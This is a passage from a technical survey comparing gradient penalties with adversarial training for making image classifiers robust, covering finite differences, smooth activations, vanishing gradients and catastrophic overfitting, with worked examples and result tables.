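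In the distributional version, the best perturbation of one example depends on the gradients of all the others. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* therefore re-estimates the root mean square from a tenth of the training set before each batch and uses it to set the budget for a 20-step attack on the batch. After at most 20 epochs of this training, a network originally trained against pointwise attacks improved from 42.99% to 50.53% under distributional attack and from 57.05% to 59.99% under pointwise attack. The comparison is with the network before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from training longer. Three networks originally trained on much larger datasets gained 1.15 to 4.86 points under distributional attack but lost 1.43 to 3.05 points under pointwise attack.

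### The same slope but different objectives

The equivalence proofs compare the objectives as the budget goes to zero. In that limit, adversarial training and the gradient penalty have the same value and the same slope, so they initially push the weights in the same direction. This explains why methods that look unrelated can behave alike, and it lets researchers transfer results between them. But the methods aren't interchangeable at the budgets people use. Ororbia and colleagues write that earlier methods "actually" optimise the DataGrad objective, but this relies on $\phi$ being small enough for the finite difference to approximate a derivative. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.25 per pixel, which is a quarter of the pixel range.

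The slope is also a poor guide to how much retraining helps. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* proves that, to first order in $\epsilon$, the best robust weights do no better than the best clean weights. Changing the weights by order $\epsilon$ lowers the penalty term by order $\epsilon^2$, since the penalty already has a factor of $\epsilon$. The benefit of robust training is then of the same order as the remainder the formula omits. The exception is when several sets of weights minimise the clean loss equally well, because selecting the one with the smallest penalty gives a gain of order $\epsilon$. This exception may matter for large networks, which can usually fit their training data in many ways.

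At larger budgets, minimising the two objectives can lead to very different weights. In the earlier one-weight logistic example with a budget of 2, the penalised loss approaches zero as $w$ grows. The loss on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs is lowest at $w=0$, because for a positive weight the attack moves the input from 1 to $-1$ without changing its label.

The penalty can also make a convex training problem non-convex, as in the one-weight squared-error example. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) suggests using the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball as a convex substitute.

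Bai and colleagues give some evidence of where the first-order estimate stops working for trained networks. They use the estimate to approximate a lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack, relative to its clean accuracy. For one common architecture, computing this bound and a matching upper bound took 0.55 seconds per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for the standard suite of attacks. The bounds were reliable at small budgets, but at 8/255 the supposed lower bound was higher than the measured value for some of the 60 networks they tested.

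## Does the penalty make deep networks robust?

A gradient penalty makes deep networks much more robust, but adversarial training still does better at the budgets that benchmarks use. The two methods performed almost identically in the CIFAR-10 comparison, which used a small budget. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, an ordinary network classifies no attacked images correctly, a penalised network about 52%, and an adversarially trained network of the same size about 56%.

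### Computing the penalty

Minimising $L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_*$ by gradient descent requires the derivative of $\|g\|_*$ with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation computes it exactly. A first backward pass gives the input gradient $g$, and a second differentiates its norm. The second pass has to backpropagate through the first, so it is slow and uses a lot of memory.

A finite difference, as in DataGrad, takes less computation. It estimates $\|g\|_*$ by dividing $L(x+hv)-L(x)$ by a short step $h$, where $v$ is the vector of norm 1 that maximises $g\cdot v$. When $h=\epsilon$, the penalised loss becomes $L(x+\epsilon v)$, which for an L-infinity budget is the loss on the FGSM example. One-step adversarial training is therefore exactly a gradient penalty computed by finite difference, with the whole budget as the step. With a much shorter step, the finite difference measures only the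 slope at $x$.

Training code normally treats $v$ as a constant during the weight update. As with DataGrad, this introduces no first-order error, because the gradient of the dual norm with respect to $g$ is $v$.

The squared-error model with $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,3)$ and correct output 0 shows how close the FGSM update comes to the exact penalty's. Its L1 penalty is $|w\cdot x|\,\|w\|_1$, whose weight gradient is $(-2,-10)$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the clean loss plus the penalty has the weight gradient

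$$(-1,-3)+0.1\,(-2,-10)=(-1.2,\,-4.0).$$

FGSM moves the input to $(0.9, 3.1)$, where the ordinary weight gradient is $(-1.17,-4.03)$. The difference is 0.03 in each entry and falls to 0.0003 at $\epsilon=0.01$.

### Finite differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman used finite differences because they found double backpropagation too slow for large networks. Finite differences were about 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on those for CIFAR-10.

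They penalised the *square* of the dual norm, which corresponds to a different adversary. Suppose the adversary may move any distance $t$ but pays a price of $t^2/(2\tau)$ for it. To first order, the adversary's best result is

$$\max_t\Big[t\,\|g\|_*-\frac{t^2}{2\tau}\Big]=\frac{\tau}{2}\|g\|_*^2,$$

at a distance of $\tau\|g\|_*$. This adversary moves farther where the loss is steeper, so the squared penalty presses hardest on the steepest examples.

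For L-infinity attacks, Finlay and Oberman took a finite-difference step of L2 length 0.01 along the gradient's signs. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, that step changes each value by 0.00018, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by about 174 times as much. They argue that the error of the finite difference also discourages curvature, which would help robustness. But with a step this short, the error can discourage curvature only very close to the image.

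They trained ResNeXt-34 networks with ReLUs on CIFAR-10, then attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. As accuracies, their results are:

| Training | Clean | $\epsilon=2/255$ | $\epsilon=8/255$ | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared L1 penalty, weak | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
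| Squared L1 penalty, strong | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step PGD, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty makes the networks more robust, raising accuracy at 8/255 from 1% to 41%. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about 5%, but in their figures the best networks differ by 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255. The network trained with PGD at 2/255 also beats both penalised networks on clean images and at both budgets. The penalty's advantage here is that training takes about half the time.

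On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with a squared L2 penalty in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. The penalty raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 the penalized network's accuracy was only 4.1%. An L1 penalty would have matched these attacks better. They did not train an ImageNet network with multi-step PGD because it would have taken too long, so the experiment shows that the penalty is practical at ImageNet scale but not how it compares with PGD training.

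### A transformer trained only on natural images

The strongest result for the penalty is in Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used Swin-B, the base-size version of the Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from the attention layers common in language models. Starting from an ordinarily trained network, they trained it on ImageNet for 100 more epochs, using double backpropagation to minimise

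$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|g\|_1,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{4}{255},\quad \sigma=0.225.$$

Pixel values are divided by $\sigma$ before they enter the network, so changing a pixel by $\epsilon$ changes the network's input by $\epsilon/\sigma$. The penalty is 1.5 times as strong, relative to the clean loss, as in the first-order formula. The network never trained on attacked images.

They compared it with the same architecture trained on three-step PGD examples, using the best recipe published at the time. They tested both models with AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines several gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the model's outputs.

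| Training | Clean | $\epsilon=1/255$ | $\epsilon=2/255$ | $\epsilon=4/255$ | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 4/255, with 63% of the computation. The 63% comes from counting passes through the network: training with the penalty needs five per batch and three-step PGD needs eight, while ordinary training needs two. A heavier penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%.

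Researchers distrust defences that shrink gradients, because a small gradient can make an attack fail without making the network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy against perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network, but 54% against perturbations computed on itself. If its own gradients had been misleading, the perturbations from the other network should have done more damage. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Together with the AutoAttack results, these checks are good evidence that the robustness is real.

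The same paper traces the missing 4.5 points to the part of the budget that the gradient at $x$ does not describe. At the clean images, the penalty worked as intended, and the two robust networks looked almost the same. The average L2 norm of the input gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network, and the average curvature was 0.79 and 0.75. But along the path of a PGD attack, both the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network. Its loss was lower than the other robust network's very close to the image but higher farther out. A separate measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line within the budget was more than twice as large for the penalised network.

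Some of the penalty's effect may also be wasted on images that the network already misclassifies, because flattening the loss around them cannot raise accuracy under attack. The penalised network had small gradients on many of its misclassified images, while the adversarially trained network mostly kept large gradients on the images it misclassified.

### Smooth activations

Earlier attempts to use gradient penalties on large datasets had given weak or mixed results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of this to ReLUs. Swin Transformers use a smooth activation, the GELU, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. To test the explanation, they took a ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or with a similar smooth function called SiLU, and trained each version both ways. Accuracies under AutoAttack are for a budget of 4/255:

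| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing the activation barely affected adversarial training, but it decided whether the penalty worked at all.

A single hidden unit shows why. Let the score be $a\,s(wx+b)$, where $s$ is the activation. Its slope with respect to the input is $a\,w\,s'(wx+b)$, and the derivative of that slope with respect to the bias $b$ is

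$$a\,w\,s''(wx+b).$$

For a ReLU, $s'$ is 0 or 1 and $s''$ is zero everywhere except at the kink. Take $a=1$, $w=3$, $b=0.1$ and $x=0$. The slope is 3, and lowering $b$ by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to zero. But the derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty doesn't change $b$. With a smooth activation in place of the ReLU, $s''$ is positive near the bend, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers $b$.

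*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the general result that a penalty on the gradient of a ReLU network's score sends no training signal to the biases. A penalty on the gradient of the *loss* does, because that gradient also depends on the predicted probabilities. This signal can reward the network for becoming more confident even if it becomes no more robust.

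The penalty can work in networks with ReLUs, since Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used them and became much more robust. The ResNet-50 experiment tested only one training recipe, with a strong penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse even in smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes, so activations are probably only part of why earlier attempts failed.

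More recent work suggests that activations can also be too smooth. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with activations whose maximum second derivative, $\max s''$, they could adjust. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when this maximum was between 4 and 10, for two architectures and three kinds of adversarial training. They ran each setting only once, so the ends of this range are uncertain. GELU and SiLU are well below the range, with maxima of about 0.8 and 0.5. A smooth activation with a larger maximum might therefore improve robustness under the gradient penalty too, but they tested only adversarial training.

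### Why a small penalty does not prove robustness

A network can have a tiny input gradient and still be easy to fool. The logistic example makes this plain. Its weights are $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, and the input $(1,1,0)$ has a margin of 1. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the margin to 10 but leaves the decision boundary where it was, because $w\cdot x$ and $10\,w\cdot x$ are zero at the same points. The classifier gives the same answer to every possible input as before. For an L-infinity budget of 0.5:

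| Weights multiplied by | Clean loss | L1 norm of $g$ | Predicted increase | True robust loss | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.166 | 0.083 | 0.731 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.941 | 0.471 | 1.137 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 | 7.501 | 0.286 |

With the larger weights, the formula predicts an increase of 0.0008, but the true loss rises to 7.5. This happens because the logistic loss is nearly flat at a margin of 10 but steep once the attack pushes the margin below zero.

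Training on the penalised loss encourages this rescaling, as it did in the one-weight logistic example. The clean loss plus the penalty falls from 0.784 to 0.0008 when the weights grow tenfold, even though the true robust loss gets more than six times worse. Misclassified examples counteract this, because their loss and penalty both grow with the weights, but a network that fits all its training data has no such examples.

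Shrinking the weights also reduces the gradient without moving the boundary, as the first row shows. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why one well-known defence failed. The defence raised the softmax temperature, which divides the final scores by a constant. This made the gradients smaller, but it also moved the clean loss closer to the level at which the answer changes, so an attack had to raise the loss by less. They conclude that a robust network needs a small gradient, a large gap between its clean loss and that level, and a small remainder within the budget. With the weights multiplied by 10, the first two conditions easily hold. Dividing the gap by the gradient norm and ignoring the remainder would certify the input against any budget up to 436, even though the boundary is only 0.286 away.

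Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the *score's* gradient avoids the problem, because the scale of the weights cancels out of the ratio. For a deep network, though, this ratio is only a first-order estimate of the distance.

Vanishing gradients occur in real networks too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images with ten-step PGD, which failed on about 25 of them (0.25%). The average L1 norm of the gradient was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. Such small gradients make the penalty tiny, so the 25 images looked extremely safe, but AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

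Ma and colleagues found something similar with a regulariser that includes second derivatives. It greatly improved accuracy under PGD attacks on the cross-entropy loss, but the networks were still vulnerable to AutoAttack. A network trained with a gradient penalty therefore needs testing with attacks that do not depend on the gradient the penalty suppresses.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can fail through catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to PGD during training, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes this as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training.

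Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, explain it by writing out the loss that FGSM training minimises:

$$L\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)=L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_1+\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the remainder at the FGSM point. Training can lower this sum by shrinking the gradient, as intended. It can also keep a steep gradient and bend the loss so that $\rho$ is large and negative.

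For example, suppose that after moving each pixel by $t$ in the FGSM direction, the loss is

$$0.1+40t-400t^2.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the FGSM example has a loss of 0.1, the same as the clean image, so training on it gives no further correction. Halfway between the two, the loss is 1.1, so the correct label has a probability of only a third. PGD takes smaller steps and finds this point. An exact gradient penalty would also have revealed the problem, because the slope at $x$ is 40 and the penalty is $0.1 \times 40 = 4$.

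This may be why Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw no such collapse in penalty training. They also trained the Swin Transformer with FGSM from random starting points, and it collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. A finite difference with the full budget as its step agrees with the exact derivative to first order, but only the finite difference can miss a hump in the loss between its two endpoints.

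Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat of the training with weights saved every 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two successive saves, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0, so FGSM was by then pushing the images in a direction unrelated to the harmful one.

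Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the collapsed weights back towards the robust ones.

His explanation overlaps with the one based on rescaled weights. Larger margins flatten the cross-entropy loss around each image, and attacks with few steps stall there. During the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so anyone testing with that attack would have thought the network was improving. The images with the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first.

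Constraining the model is not enough to solve the problem. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with L2 regularisation still lost their robustness late in training, and that clipping the weights helped somewhat but made training unstable.

### Enforcing local linearity

One-step training works as intended if the loss is nearly linear throughout the budget, so several remedies penalise departures from linearity. Li and Yu add the term

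$$\lambda\,\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|,\qquad\lambda=0.5,$$

to the training loss. Their attack takes one step from a random starting point and seeks out perturbations where this term is large as well as ones that cause errors. They call the method SEAT. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant and a budget of 8/255, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts as well as AutoAttack. Multiplying their time per epoch by the number of epochs gives the last column:

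| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 104 |
| FGSM with random start | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 39 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.5% | 52.9% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 99 |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 45 |
| Seven-step PGD | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 540 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 1,320 |

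Gradient alignment encourages input gradients to point in the same direction throughout the perturbation budget. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of the predictions.

Plain FGSM training scored 78.4% under FGSM, the highest in that column, but collapsed to 0% under AutoAttack. SEAT prevented the collapse and matched TRADES under PGD in about 3% of the time, although it scored 2.1 points lower under AutoAttack. The linearity term accounts for only part of SEAT's improvement over plain FGSM training. A random start alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 41.5%, and SEAT, which also changed the attack's loss function, added 2.8 points to that.

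Li and Yu also plotted the linearity error during training. In the FGSM network it jumped just as PGD accuracy collapsed, while in the TRADES network it stayed negligible. These experiments support the method better than the accompanying theory does. Their proof of a bound on the linearity error assumes that the loss rises by exactly $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which is true only if that error is zero.

Other remedies adapt the step size to each image or reuse perturbations from earlier in training, according to the survey in *SORA* (2026).

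### How the best adversarial training compares

On ImageNet, adversarial training still outperforms the penalty. A larger Swin Transformer trained on PGD examples reached 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, against 52.48% for the best penalised network, although some of that gap comes from size. Three-step PGD is still used to train such models, including the large Swin and ConvNeXt networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

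The gap between the penalty and PGD training on CIFAR-10 is larger than the results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest. At 8/255, they report 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack for the penalty and 42.05% for three-step PGD training, with clean accuracies of 77.74% and 69.81%. Their PGD network is a weak baseline, which makes the penalty's trade of robustness for clean accuracy look better than it is. A PGD baseline in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has 87.19% clean accuracy and 51.80% under attack, although the comparison is rough because the set-ups were not matched.

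A penalty can also replace the attack entirely. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises a network's response along a few especially sensitive input directions, recomputing them at every step. On MNIST, seven directions out of 784 accounted for about two thirds of the adversarial effect. Training took slightly less computation than three-step PGD, but multi-step adversarial training did substantially better at large perturbation budgets, where a method based on small perturbations should struggle.

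The best one-step method on CIFAR-10 combines an attack with a penalty. Pan computes an FGSM-style perturbation $\delta$ but doesn't train on the attacked image's label. He minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on how far $\delta$ moves the network's scores $z$ before the softmax:

$$L(x)+m\,\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2^2+\text{a second term that compares the scores across the whole batch}.$$

This has the same form as the first-order formula, with two changes that address the failures above. The step uses the attack's full length, so the penalty depends on the network's behavior away from $x$. The penalty also acts on the scores instead of the loss, so raising the network's confidence doesn't shrink it. For example, multiplying the final layer's weights by 10 makes the squared term 100 times larger.

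Even so, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops sharply. With this reset, none of the runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs. On CIFAR-100 the method scored 27.15%, slightly above a multi-step reference that needed about twice as much computation. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts away from the robust weights as well.
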